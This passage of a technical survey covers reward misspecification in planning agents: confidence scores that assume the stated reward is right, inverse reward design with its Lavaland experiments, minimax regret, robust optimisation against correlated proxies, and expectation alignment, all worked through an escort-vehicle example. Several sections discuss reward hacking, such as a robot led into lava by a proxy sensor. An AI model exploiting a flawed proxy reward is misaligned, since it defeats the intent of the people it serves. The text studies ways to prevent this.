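The constant k controls how sharply the score changes when gains and losses are nearly balanced. The paper's illustration uses k = 1. A score of 0 means that gains and losses balance exactly. If a policy is equally likely to return 25 or −5 and the minimum is 0, the ratio is 5 and the score is two-thirds.

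The ratio comes from finance, where analysts use it to judge whether an investment's possible gains justify its possible losses. Israelsen and colleagues chose it partly because people tend to see results as gains or losses from a reference point. It belongs to a family of measures that raise each margin to a power, α. With α = 0, the ratio is the odds of clearing the minimum. Israelsen and colleagues usually set α = 1, so that the size of the shortfall also counts.

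The following table applies the calculation to the escort problem with a minimum of 0 and k = 1.

| | Fast, stated reward | Fast, intended reward | Slow, stated reward | Slow, intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper partial moment | 72 | 72 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| Lower partial moment | 12 | 102 | 3.2 | 21.2 |
| Ratio | 6 | 0.71 | 12.25 | 1.85 |
| Score | 0.71 | −0.17 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

For the fast road, the upper moment is 0.90 × 80 = 72 under either reward. The lower moment is 0.10 × 120 = 12 with the stated penalty and 0.10 × 1,020 = 102 with the intended one. So the planner would report fairly high confidence in a trip that the supervisor, using her intended penalty, would rate below her minimum.

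When k = 1, the score equals the average return minus z*, divided by the average distance of returns from z*, so its sign depends only on whether the average return exceeds the minimum, z*. On the fast road the average return is 70 − 0.1c, so the score is positive for any penalty c below 700.

Under the stated reward, the planner prefers the fast road, but the slow road has a higher score. Israelsen and colleagues would ideally want the score to rank policies in the same order as the planner's value function, but dividing by the average distance can change that order. This mismatch does not reveal the reward error, because it can also occur without one. If the supervisor and the planner agreed on a penalty of 200, the fast road would be better for both, but the slow road would still score higher, by 0.77 to 0.53.

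The score is also ambiguous, even when the reward is right. A moderately positive value can mean that small gains are likely and large losses very unlikely, or that small losses are likely and there is a slight chance of a huge gain. One suggested way to distinguish these cases is to vary the minimum or use a higher value of α.

### A score that assumes the reward is right

According to the 2018 paper, Aitken and colleagues derived outcome assessment with the other four factors set to +1, the maximum. This assumes a perfect model, a perfectly interpreted command and reward, an optimal policy and a familiar task. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, report that work on both completed factors still held the earlier ones, including the understanding of user intent, at ideal levels.

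The fast road's 0.71 is how favourable the trip looks on the condition that the stated reward is what the supervisor wants. Holding the other factors fixed was a sensible way to begin because it let the researchers study one source of difficulty at a time. But the result can mislead a supervisor who sees only a phrase such as "good confidence", which leaves out the condition.

The framework does not require the score to use the planner's reward. Israelsen and colleagues deliberately separate the standard for judging outcomes from the function that the planner maximises, and they recommend total reward as the measure only where it meaningfully reflects the user's preferences. In a later version, generalised outcome assessment, the user sorts outcomes into ranked classes and names the lowest acceptable one. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* applies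 this version to aircraft. The ratio becomes:

Σ (z − z* + 1) P(z), over classes from z* up, ÷ Σ (z* − z) P(z), over classes below z*

Suppose the supervisor ranks capture as 1, an exit after more than 50 steps as 2 and a faster exit as 3, and will accept 2 or better. The ratio is then (2 × 0.90)/(1 × 0.10) = 18 for the fast road and 0.98/0.02 = 49 for the slow road. Neither ratio includes the capture penalty, so an error in the penalty cannot distort the assessment of a given road. But the planner still uses the faulty reward to choose its road. The ranks also introduce another trade-off, because they place capture one rank below a late exit, however much worse the supervisor considers capture.

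Experiments suggest that people can use these scores well when the goal is clear. In a study described by Israelsen and Ahmed, 255 people recruited online each decided whether to send out a delivery truck in 40 randomly assigned cases. Participants who saw reports on outcomes, solver quality or both achieved clearly higher total scores than those who saw neither. Their trust in the truck rose less, and they took about as long to decide. The experimenters paid participants for successful deliveries and penalised them heavily for captures and lightly for cancelled trips, so the experimenters had decided in advance how bad a capture was. The study did not test what happens when a user's own trade-off differs from the planner's.

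Tests of accuracy have a similar gap. The researchers check outcome assessments with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A planner that correctly predicts a 10% chance of capture on the fast road earns the same Brier score whether its penalty for capture is 100 or 1,000. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a recent study of self-assessment in robots and other embodied agents, likewise tests whether an agent's judgements match the facts and whether its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. Neither method tests whether the agent's idea of success matches the user's.

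### Coverage and correctness

Israelsen and colleagues have not calculated the factor for alignment with user intent, but they describe two things it would have to measure, coverage and correctness. Coverage is how far the parts of the MDP form a necessary and sufficient description of everything relevant to the task. Correctness is how far the preferences in the MDP agree with the user's.

Setting the capture penalty to 100 instead of 1,000 is a failure of correctness. The model already contains captures and delays, so the supervisor and the planner can rank the same gambles and compare their rankings. Existing methods for this kind of comparison include inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's behaviour. Israelsen and colleagues think these methods could be adapted to measure correctness. They also note that existing work on aligning objectives mostly assumes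 that coverage is complete.

Suppose instead that the supervisor cares whether the VIP is thrown about on rough ground, but the state records only the positions of the vehicle and the pursuer. Two trips through the same junctions at the same times are then identical in the planner's states, so no choice of penalties can give them different rewards, even if one trip injures the VIP. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues allows for a designer who observes more than the machine does, so an exact reward may exist based on what the supervisor sees but be impossible to write using the planner's states.

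Coverage is harder to measure because it requires comparing the model with everything that matters to the user. A program can list the states in an MDP, but there is no list of those things to compare them with. Israelsen and colleagues connect this with the much larger problem of deciding what any AI system needs to represent.

A measure of coverage should rise when a relevant state is added and fall when one is removed or merged with another. It should not change when the same model is rewritten in a different form. For example, the escort model covers just as much whether it identifies junctions by number or by street name. Infinitely many MDPs can describe a task equally well, so a measure that only counted states or features would fail this requirement.

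A measure would also have to distinguish what a model could express from what it does express. If the state records which road the vehicle is on, the model can represent a forbidden road, but it doesn't do so unless the designer gives that road a penalty. The designer can fix this omission by adding only a new term to the reward, whereas accounting for the passenger's injuries requires new states and probably new sensors. Israelsen and colleagues know of no current technique that can answer either question. They suggest that language models could help by asking users about their goals, and that learned representations might reveal what a candidate model lacks.

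### Why the dependence runs one way

Among the five factors, outcome assessment is trustworthy only if the solver is good enough, and both depend on an adequate model. In the simulation with the unfinished policy, outcome assessment correctly gave −1, but a supervisor would also have needed to see a low solver-quality score to identify the cause.

Confidence in the solver doesn't depend on the outcome assessment in the same way. A very good solver can face a road network with no safe way out, and the resulting low outcome score isn't evidence against the solver. Israelsen and colleagues use this asymmetry as a partial safeguard, since users who see low confidence in an earlier stage can avoid relying on a confident result from a later one.

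The same reasoning applies to intent. Doubt about the capture penalty is a reason to doubt the fast road's score of 0.71, which depends on that penalty. The score can't show whether the penalty is right, because the planner would calculate 0.71 whether the supervisor had intended a penalty of 100 or 1,000.

It also affects how the factors could be combined. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that a planner might report all five separately or use the lowest as its overall confidence. Using the lowest would be cautious if the planner could calculate every factor. But if it fills in the missing one by assuming that it has understood the user's intent perfectly, that factor is always +1 and can never lower the overall confidence.

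## Second view: treat the stated reward as evidence about intent

A planner can allow for a wrong capture penalty by treating the number as evidence of what the supervisor wants, but it then needs a way to interpret that evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a method for this called inverse reward design. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by her own standards, in the situations she had in mind, so the reward may give almost no evidence of what she wants in other situations.

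They compare this with ordinary conversation. Listeners usually take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Similarly, the planner has to consider what other rewards the designer could have written and what behaviour each would have produced.

### From one written reward to many possible ones

The method describes each course of events by a list of features, φ, and a reward by a list of weights, w, so that the return is w · φ. In the escort problem the features are exits, steps and captures, and the stated weights are 100, −1 and −100. The model of the designer is:

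P(ŵ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β · w* · φ̂)

Here ŵ stands for the stated weights, w* for the intended ones and M for the environment she had in mind. φ̂ is the average list of features that a planner using ŵ would produce in M, so w* · φ̂ is what that behaviour is worth to her. The constant β represents her skill. At zero she writes rewards at random, and at high values she almost always writes one that works. Bayes' rule then turns the model around:

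P(w* = w | ŵ, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̂) / Z(w)

P(w) is the planner's belief before it sees the stated reward, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · w · φ̂) over every reward she might have written.

Suppose the supervisor can write a capture penalty of 100 or 1,000, and the planner starts with an 80% belief that she means 100. She writes 100. If she was thinking of a quiet network, where the fast road carries a 1% risk of capture and the slow road none, either penalty would send the vehicle down the fast road, so her choice is not evidence for either and the belief stays at 80%. If she was thinking of the network with risks of 10% and 2%, the two penalties would send the vehicle down different roads. With β = 0.05, she would write 100 about 77% of the time if she meant it and 8% of the time if she meant 1,000, so the belief rises to 97%.

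Z(w) matters even in the quiet case, where a trip on the fast road is worth 78 with a penalty of 100 and 69 with a penalty of 1,000. Without Z(w), the planner would raise its belief in the lower penalty to 86% simply because that penalty gives every risky trip a higher value.

Z(w) is very hard to compute because it covers every reward the designer could have written, and the planner must solve a full planning problem for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One draws a limited sample of possible rewards, plans with each and adds up the results. The other replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over courses of events. This turns the problem into a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, as if the designer had demonstrated the behaviour φ̂ about β times, where β is larger the more skilled the planner assumes she is.

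### Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in Lavaland, a grid where a simulated robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. One robot followed the stated reward literally. The others used one of the two approximations to infer a distribution over intended rewards, then planned for the worst case among rewards sampled from it. The paper compared the share of runs in which each robot touched lava.

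In the side-effect condition, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava, but the designer's map gave no evidence about lava's weight. In the reward-hacking condition, the robot had two sensors that agreed about every terrain on the designer's map. On the test maps, the first sensor registered lava as grass and the second registered it as the target, so a reward that relied on the second sensor could lead the robot into the lava.

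In two harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell instead of a terrain label, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer had forgotten that lava might exist, and wanted to give +1 to the target, +0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. In one version she fitted a reward directly to the raw numbers, and in the other she trained a classifier for the three terrains and attached the rewards to its output.

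The robots that inferred a distribution touched lava less often than the robot that took the stated reward literally. This held in the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions, and when the designer had fitted her reward to the raw numbers. The classifier version was much harder for every method, because a classifier that has never seen lava must give it one of its existing labels, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava cell as the target.

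The robots avoided lava because the plausible rewards gave it different values, not because any robot had worked out that lava is harmful. The measure counts only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. The researchers also chose their planning method through a preliminary comparison on the side-effect and reward-hacking versions, which may have inflated the results there.

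### Why averaging is not enough

A planner that chooses the plan with the highest expected return over a distribution of rewards behaves as if the mean reward were exact. Each return is w · φ, so averaging the returns gives the same answer as averaging the weights first.

In the escort problem, if the vehicle assigns 80% probability to a penalty of 100 and 20% to a penalty of 1,000, the mean penalty is 280. The fast road is then worth 42 and the slow road 32.4, so the vehicle takes the fast road. It would switch only if the probability of the 1,000 penalty rose above one third, which would put the mean above 400. The forecast of 42 is also wrong under either penalty, since the trip is worth 60 if the penalty is 100 and −30 if it is 1,000.

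Averaging is reasonable if the planner's beliefs are sound, because the fast road then has an 80% chance of gaining 24 and a 20% chance of losing 48, which is a good bet. But for situations the designer never considered, those beliefs come almost entirely from the planner's starting assumptions. The average also depends on each reward's units, which are arbitrary. Tripling every number in the reward that includes the 1,000 penalty would lower the fast road's average value to 30 and raise the slow road's to 39.6.

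Worst-case planning finds each plan's lowest return under any candidate reward, then picks the plan for which that return is highest. The fast road's lowest return is −30 and the slow road's is 18, so the vehicle takes the slow road. In practice the planner uses a sample of rewards, which can miss the worst one. A penalty assigned a 20% probability would be absent from ten random draws about 11% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had better results when they let the worst reward change from step to step than when they fixed one for the whole route. Letting it change is more cautious, but it also means that no single draw has to be the worst for every terrain.

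### The need for a reference point

Adding a constant to all the returns under one reward doesn't change the choice of a planner that uses only that reward, or of one that averages returns across rewards. It can change the choice of a worst-case planner, which compares returns from different rewards. The next table uses the same two penalties and changes only which plan is assigned a return of zero.

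| Plan that counts as zero | Fast road, lowest return | Slow road, lowest return | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying at home | −30 | 18 | Slow |
| Taking the slow road | −48 | 0 | Slow |
| Taking the fast road | 0 | −24 | Fast |

Whichever road is the reference point looks safe because it scores zero under every candidate reward, so someone has to choose it deliberately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three options. Using the robot's starting state makes it stay put when the candidate rewards differ widely. Using the average features from the designer's map makes it return to behaviour that was typical of that map. The third option compares each route with the other routes available under the same reward. The second option worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps were so similar to the designer's map, and the researchers expected the best choice to vary from case to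 case.

Worst-case planning also misses opportunities. They point out that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. If the escort supervisor did mean 100, she loses 24 every time the vehicle takes the slow road. The loss can be larger if the candidates include an extreme one. With a penalty of 4,000, even the slow road is worth −42, so a worst-case planner that includes 4,000 among its candidates will keep the vehicle at home, however low a probability it assigns to that penalty.

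### Minimax regret

An older approach compares each plan with the best plan available under the same reward. The planner works out the regret of each plan under every candidate reward, finds the largest, and picks the plan for which this largest regret is smallest:

min over π of max over r of [V_r(best plan for r) − V_r(π)]

The comparison removes the arbitrary zero, and it makes excessive caution count as a loss.

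| | Fast road | Slow road | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return with a penalty of 100 | 60 | 36 | 0 |
| Return with a penalty of 1,000 | −30 | 18 | 0 |
| Return with a penalty of 4,000 | −330 | −42 | 0 |
| Lowest return | −330 | −42 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 330 | 42 | 60 |

Worst-case planning keeps the vehicle at home, while minimax regret sends it down the slow road. If the supervisor meant 100, staying home would fall short of the best choice by 60, which is more than the slow road's largest possible shortfall of 42.

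*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies the minimax regret rule to planners whose reward is only partly specified, and credits the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. The paper describes a game in which the planner picks a policy and an adversary then picks the reward that maximizes that policy's regret. Finding the planner's best policy is intractable in general, but *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) makes the search more efficient by looking for policies that are optimal under at least one possible reward. The rule can also cover a faulty world model. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) applies it when both the transition probabilities and the costs are uncertain, and *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with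 Small Sets of Policies* (2026) also lets the starting conditions vary.

Minimax regret can favor choosing a road at random. If the penalty is either 100 or 1,000, the slow road's largest regret is 24, but a vehicle that took the fast road on a random third of its trips would have an expected regret of only 16 under either penalty. Few supervisors would want a convoy's route chosen at random. The rule also still depends on the units of each reward. Tripling every number in the reward with the 100 penalty would raise the slow road's largest regret to 72, and the vehicle would take the fast road.

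### Collecting better evidence

The planner needs less caution if the designer provides more informative evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each environment instead of one for all of them. A program then combines the rewards by multiplying the probabilities that the designer model assigns to each. In the quiet escort network, any penalty below 3,900 makes the planner choose the fast road, and in the risky one, any penalty above 400 makes it choose the slow road. A supervisor who wrote 100 for the first and 1,000 for the second would be right in both, and together the two answers point to a penalty between 400 and 3,900.

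They tested this with 30 people on a grid of coloured terrains and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Each participant used sliders to set the weights for five environments, both separately and all together. Setting them separately took 51.4% less time on average, and the resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret in new environments. The program planned with the mean of its distribution, so the lower regret came from better evidence rather than caution.

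In follow-up experiments, the advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features, and it disappeared when each contained two or all five. Regret was also lower in environments where few rewards would produce the right behaviour, because a correct answer there rules out more alternatives. In all these experiments, Ratner and colleagues showed participants the desired route and asked them to reproduce it, which tests how well people can turn a known aim into numbers but not whether they would have thought of the right aim.

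Separate rewards still show only which behaviour the designer thinks is best in each environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who trains a program to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. The program learns to choose a $7 nonstop daytime flight, and she is satisfied. But she never told it that she dislikes overnight flights, because it had never wrongly picked one, and it wrongly picks one from the next set of flights.

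They solve this by having Alice choose between a few reward functions at a time, including ones that would lead to second-best flights. If she prefers a reward that picks an $8 daytime flight to one that picks a $6 overnight flight, the program can infer that she dislikes flying overnight. It selects the question with the highest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about her answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if her intended reward were known. The subtraction screens out questions whose answers are hard to predict only because Alice herself would be unsure.

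In simulations, asking small questions led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, after as few as five answers. The answers came from the same designer model that the program used to interpret them, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with real people. The method also can't learn a weight for anything missing from the training environment, such as the lava in Lavaland.

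### Planning against every correlated reward

Two papers from 2026 don't model the designer. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from a reference policy whose behaviour people already accept. It assumes that the stated and intended rewards have a known correlation, ρ, across the situations that this policy visits. The planner then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across all rewards with that correlation.

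This worst case has an exact formula. Scale the stated reward so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and let D measure how far the new policy's occupancy frequencies depart from the reference policy's. The planner maximises:

ρ · V̂(π) − √(1 − ρ²) · √(D(π) − V̂(π)²)

The first term increases with stated reward, and the second subtracts a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour. At ρ = 0.9 their weights are 0.9 and 0.44, and at ρ = 0.3 they are 0.3 and 0.95. If the assumed correlation is right and the policy stays within situations that the reference policy visits, its gain in intended reward over the reference policy is at least the value of this formula. Outside those situations, the correlation puts no limit on how low the intended reward can be.

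They compared this max-min method with ORPO, which also penalises departures from a reference policy but treats a single stated reward as correct. Zero in the table is the reference policy's score.

| Task | Intended return, ORPO | Intended return, max-min | Worst-case return, ORPO | Worst-case return, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic response | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
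| Blood glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model training | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The worst case improved on every task, sometimes by a lot. But the max-min policies earned less intended reward on three of the five tasks, because they also guard against rewards that nobody had in mind. In a variant for traffic control, Liu and colleagues allowed only rewards built from known features such as speed and the distance between cars. This variant recovered almost all of the lost return, reaching 16.46, but its worst case over unrestricted rewards was −11,900.

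The method depends heavily on ρ, and there is no principled way to choose it. In traffic control, seven of the nine values they tried produced a policy that did worse on the intended reward than the reference policy. They chose the value with the best worst-case return, which they could do without knowing the intended reward, and it was one of the two that worked. They suggest applying minimax regret to ρ in future work.

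A high correlation between stated and intended returns is not very reassuring. If a reference policy used both escort roads equally often, the correlation across its trips would be 0.94, even though optimizing the stated reward leads to the wrong road.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha uses disagreement as a warning sign. The program trains several estimators of each action's value, collects several ratings of its reward, and divides the average estimated value, μ, by a number that grows with the disagreement among the estimators, σ_m, and among the raters, σ_h. With the paper's settings, the score is:

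J = μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h)

An action with an estimated value of 10 and a disagreement of 1 from each source scores 3.3, so the program would choose an action certain to be worth 4 over it. On a grid with three traps that gave a tempting reward, this program visited the traps 274 times in the last 100 training episodes, 93.6% fewer than the 4,289.5 visits by a standard learning program.

The program avoided the traps but may not have done the task. On a smaller grid, its average intended return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the standard program. A program would also get −4.0 by wandering until time ran out, because each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and the limit is 40 steps. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between the trap-avoiding program's observed and intended returns, but the returns it lists, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

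The method assumes that reward errors are larger where disagreement is larger. In the experiment this was true by design, because the three raters were simulated and one of them gave erratic ratings at the traps. Real errors may cause no disagreement. If everyone who reviewed the escort reward thought 100 looked reasonable, the program would not discount it. The formula also raises the score of negative values as disagreement grows. An action worth −30 with a total disagreement of 2 scores −10, so the program would choose it over an action worth −20 with no disagreement.

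### Wrong assumptions about the designer

Inverse reward design can find the intended reward only if something close to it is among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighting of the three would describe what the designer wants. In the escort problem, no capture penalty describes the preferences of a supervisor who will accept any delay to keep the risk below 5%.

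More evidence can hide this problem without solving it. Mindermann and colleagues ran simulations in which the intended reward depended on combinations of features, but the program considered only simple weighted sums. The program became nearly certain about the reward and still made poor choices in new environments. When they let it consider combinations, it learned the intended reward well, even though its questions still used only weighted sums. A planner's confidence in its best candidate therefore doesn't show that the intended reward was among the candidates it considered.

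*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the premise that the intended reward is too complex to write down exactly. It assumes only that, given the intended reward, the stated one does not depend on the environment where the machine will act. Inverse reward design also requires a known training environment and a model of how designers make mistakes.

That model assumes that mistakes are random and serious ones are rare, but real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the supervisor means a penalty of 1,000 but always writes 100, perhaps because she thinks of it as a percentage. If she does this for three risky networks and the planner treats each as independent evidence, its belief in the wrong penalty will rise from 80% to more than 99.9%. Writing a separate reward for each environment would make this worse, because the planner would count each repeated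 error as new evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic errors and propose studying them with real designers.

The planner may also be wrong about what the designer could have written. If the software accepts no penalty above 100, a supervisor who wants 1,000 will enter 100, so the planner can't tell from that entry whether she wanted 100 or more. A planner that doesn't know about the limit will conclude that she rejected 1,000. The article *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* classifies such mistakes by whether the best option was available to both the person and the robot or only to the robot, and describes experiments on them in another grid with lava.

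Inverse reward design and its successors also assume that an intended reward exists. Mechergui and Sreedharan dispute this. If they are right, it is unclear what it means for a planner to be 80% confident that a particular penalty is the intended one.

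## Third view: intent is a set of expectations about behaviour

The escort supervisor probably first pictured the convoy leaving the network without meeting the pursuer, then looked for numbers, such as a capture penalty, that would make the vehicle behave that way. Mechergui and Sreedharan base their account of reward errors, called expectation alignment, on this order of events. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) had already traced wrongly specified goals to the gap between the behaviour people expect and the behaviour a machine generates.

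### From expectations to a reward

In this account, an expectation consists of a set of states, a relation such as "equal to" or "greater than", and a number from 0 to 1. Together they limit a policy's total occupancy frequency in those states. The supervisor's wish to avoid capture becomes a frequency of 0 for the captured state, and her wish to escape becomes a frequency above 0 for the exit. Mechergui and Sreedharan claim only that these numbers can represent what people expect, not that people think in them.

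She could give the planner this list instead of a reward. But the list might be very long, whereas a few lines of code can define a reward for every state. She would also tend to leave out states she wrongly believes the machine cannot reach.

The user chooses a reward using her own model of the task, which may differ from the machine's, and her idea of which policies a planner would pick. A reward is "human-sufficient" if, in her model, every policy she thinks the planner might pick would meet all her expectations. A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if, in the machine's model, at least one optimal policy breaks an expectation.

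This definition covers plans but not forecasts. With a stated capture penalty of 401 and an intended one of 1,000, the vehicle takes the road the supervisor wants but overestimates that road's value by about 12 points. If she expects only that it will take that road, the reward is not misspecified under this definition, even though the forecast is wrong. However, if two roads are equally good under the stated reward and one breaks an expectation, the reward is misspecified even if the planner happens to take the other.

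A human-sufficient reward can fail because the user is wrong about what the machine's actions do, because the planner picks a policy she did not foresee, or because she misjudges whether a policy meets her expectations. People are bad at reasoning about probabilities, so the last mistake is easy to make. The framework does not cover errors in writing the reward down, such as a bug in the reward's code.

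### Two switches

Mechergui and Sreedharan use a small example to show how serious the first kind of mistake can be. A machine can press one of two switches, A or B. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the machine can't act again afterwards. The user wants it to reach the safe state and never the unsafe one, but is mistaken about which switch leads to which.

| | User's model | Machine's model |
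|---|---|---|
| Switch A leads to | Safe state | Unsafe state |
| Switch B leads to | Unsafe state | Safe state |
| Reward needed for a safe result | More for A than for B | More for B than for A |

No reward can satisfy both columns, and equal rewards do not help. The user might approve them if she thought the planner would break the tie by pressing A, but pressing A is also optimal in the machine's model, where it leads to the unsafe state.

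This example proves the theorem that, for some pairs of models and sets of expectations, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified in the machine's model. The user knows exactly what she wants, and the machine is able to do it. A reward function that gives B a higher value would make the machine do it, but she would reject that function because in her model it leads to the unsafe state. So a search for a single true reward that is correct in both the user's model and the machine's can fail even when the user is certain of her goal.

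A reward of 1 for arriving in the safe state and 0 for arriving in the unsafe one would express her preferences between outcomes correctly in both models. The theorem does not rule this out, because its proof attaches rewards to actions taken in states, and the end states allow no actions, so only the two presses can be rewarded. Rewarding arrival works whenever the user wants the machine to reach one state and stay out of certain others, as long as some policy in each model can do both. The designer sets a reward of 1 in the goal state and a penalty in the forbidden states large enough that any policy that might enter one has a negative expected return.

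Abel and colleagues found the opposite case. Their user wants particular actions in particular states, but the reward can depend only on the state, and the effects of the actions are reversed between two environments. Each environment has a suitable reward, but no such reward works in both, whereas a reward that depends on the actions would.

Numerical limits are harder to handle this way. Suppose the escort supervisor expects captures in at most 5% of trips and trips of at most 50 steps, but her beliefs about the two roads are out of date.

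| | Steps | Chance of capture | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short road, her model | 20 | 4% | Yes |
| Long road, her model | 60 | 2% | No |
| Short road, machine's model | 20 | 6% | No |
| Long road, machine's model | 50 | 5% | Yes |

An exit still adds 100 and each step subtracts 1. In her model, the planner takes the short road only if the capture penalty is below 1,900. In the machine's model, it takes the long road only if the penalty is above 2,900. No penalty meets both conditions, even though this reward depends on captures, exits and time, the things she cares about. If someone showed her the current figures, she could choose a penalty that worked.

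Her two limits mean the same thing in both models, so Mechergui and Sreedharan want the machine to look for an "expectation-aligned" policy, which meets the user's expectations in the machine's own model, or to recognise that none exists.

### Working back from the reward

The machine isn't given the user's expectations, so it has to infer them. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm handles only expectations about which states the user wants the machine to visit and which she wants it to avoid. It also assumes that the machine knows the user's model and that the user expects the machine to find an optimal policy.

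If the user approved the reward, every optimal policy in her model must meet her expectations. The only possible forbidden states are therefore those that no optimal policy visits, and the only possible goal states are those that every optimal policy visits.

The algorithm finds the lists by linear programming, a standard way to maximise a weighted sum under constraints. The unknowns are the occupancy frequencies, x(s, a), and they must satisfy:

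Σₐ x(s, a) = δ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) · T(s′, a′, s), for every state s

Σ x(s, a) · r̂(s, a) = V̂

Here δ(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others, and T(s′, a′, s) is the probability, in the user's model, that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The first line makes the visits to each state equal the arrivals there. V̂ is the highest expected return possible in the user's model, so the second line admits only optimal policies. For each state, one program then maximises the number of visits. If the maximum is 0, the state may be forbidden. Another program requires 0 visits, and if it has no solution, the state may be a goal.

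Looking only for high and low rewards would be less reliable, because people often reward intermediate steps to guide the machine, and they may give no reward or penalty to states they are sure it will reach or never reach.

A final program switches to the machine's transition model and looks for a policy that visits every possible goal and avoids every state that may be forbidden, with a penalty for each requirement the policy breaks. If it finds a policy that breaks none, the machine can act without asking anything. Otherwise, the machine asks about the states in the broken requirements, with questions such as "do I need to avoid this state?" Each answer either confirms a requirement or removes it, and the program runs again.

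In the switch problem, the algorithm doesn't need to ask the user any questions. The stated reward is for pressing A, which in the user's model always leads to the safe state and never to the unsafe one. The algorithm treats these two outcomes as her expectations, finds that pressing B meets them in the machine's model, and presses B despite the stated reward. If the user's model of the switches is correct and the machine's is wrong, the algorithm makes the machine press the wrong switch, when following her reward literally would have been safe.

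The final program also contains no reward, so it does not prefer a short trip to a long one if both meet the expectations.

### The comparison with inverse reward design

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid, with five random versions of each size. The simulated user's model contained a mistake, such as an obstacle in the wrong place or a passage she did not know about. These are the average results for the largest grid of each kind:

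| Task | Grid | Questions asked by their algorithm | Expectations broken by modified inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 6 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 1 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 1.42 |

Their algorithm took up to 225 seconds on these grids and broke no expectations, while the modified method took less than a second. A third method, which chooses its questions by minimax regret, solved none of the problems within its 30-minute limit.

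The modified method did not infer a probability distribution over intended rewards, which is the defining step of inverse reward design. Instead, the researchers gave it the two lists of candidates, put a high reward on the possible goals and a negative one on the states that might be forbidden, and had it find the best policy without being able to ask questions. The comparison therefore shows that checking the lists with the user is better than acting on them directly, but it is weak evidence about how the full method would have done. The perfect score of the researchers' own algorithm follows from its design, since the simulated user always answered correctly and the machine knew both models.

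### Subgoals that the user does not mention

A user may also leave out something she wants because she thinks it will happen anyway. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, give the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. She does not know that the city has a metro and expects to cross the river and walk through the centre. She thinks every route passes the landmarks, so she does not ask to see them. A metro route would take her to the museum but miss the landmarks.

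The method identifies bottlenecks, which are states that every path to the goal passes through in the user's model. To test a state, it assigns a heavy penalty to that state and a small reward to the goal. If the best plan still has a positive value, some path to the goal avoids the state, so the state is not a bottleneck. The method does not require the user's exact model, because it can collect the bottlenecks from a set of possible models.

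It then works out which bottlenecks it can visit on a single trip and plans its questions to minimise the expected number it must ask. It first asks about the bottlenecks it cannot reach at all. Tulli and colleagues prove that this order is optimal, because no plan can be certain to satisfy the user until she has said whether she cares about those states.

On 4 × 4 grids, the method asked an average of 2.0 to 3.3 questions, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for a baseline that asked about every candidate. On 8 × 8 grids, the method asked roughly 3.2 questions, while the baseline asked 11.6 in three of the four environments and only 3.2 in the fourth. The tests used simulated users, but the method relies on real users recognising a subgoal when asked about it, even if they could not have listed it.

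### Tasks that no reward can express

In the switch problem, better information would let the user choose a reward that works. But Abel and colleagues showed that some tasks cannot be expressed by any ordinary reward based on the current state and action, and better information would not help with these. They proved that such tasks exist whether the user states what she wants as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of courses of events.

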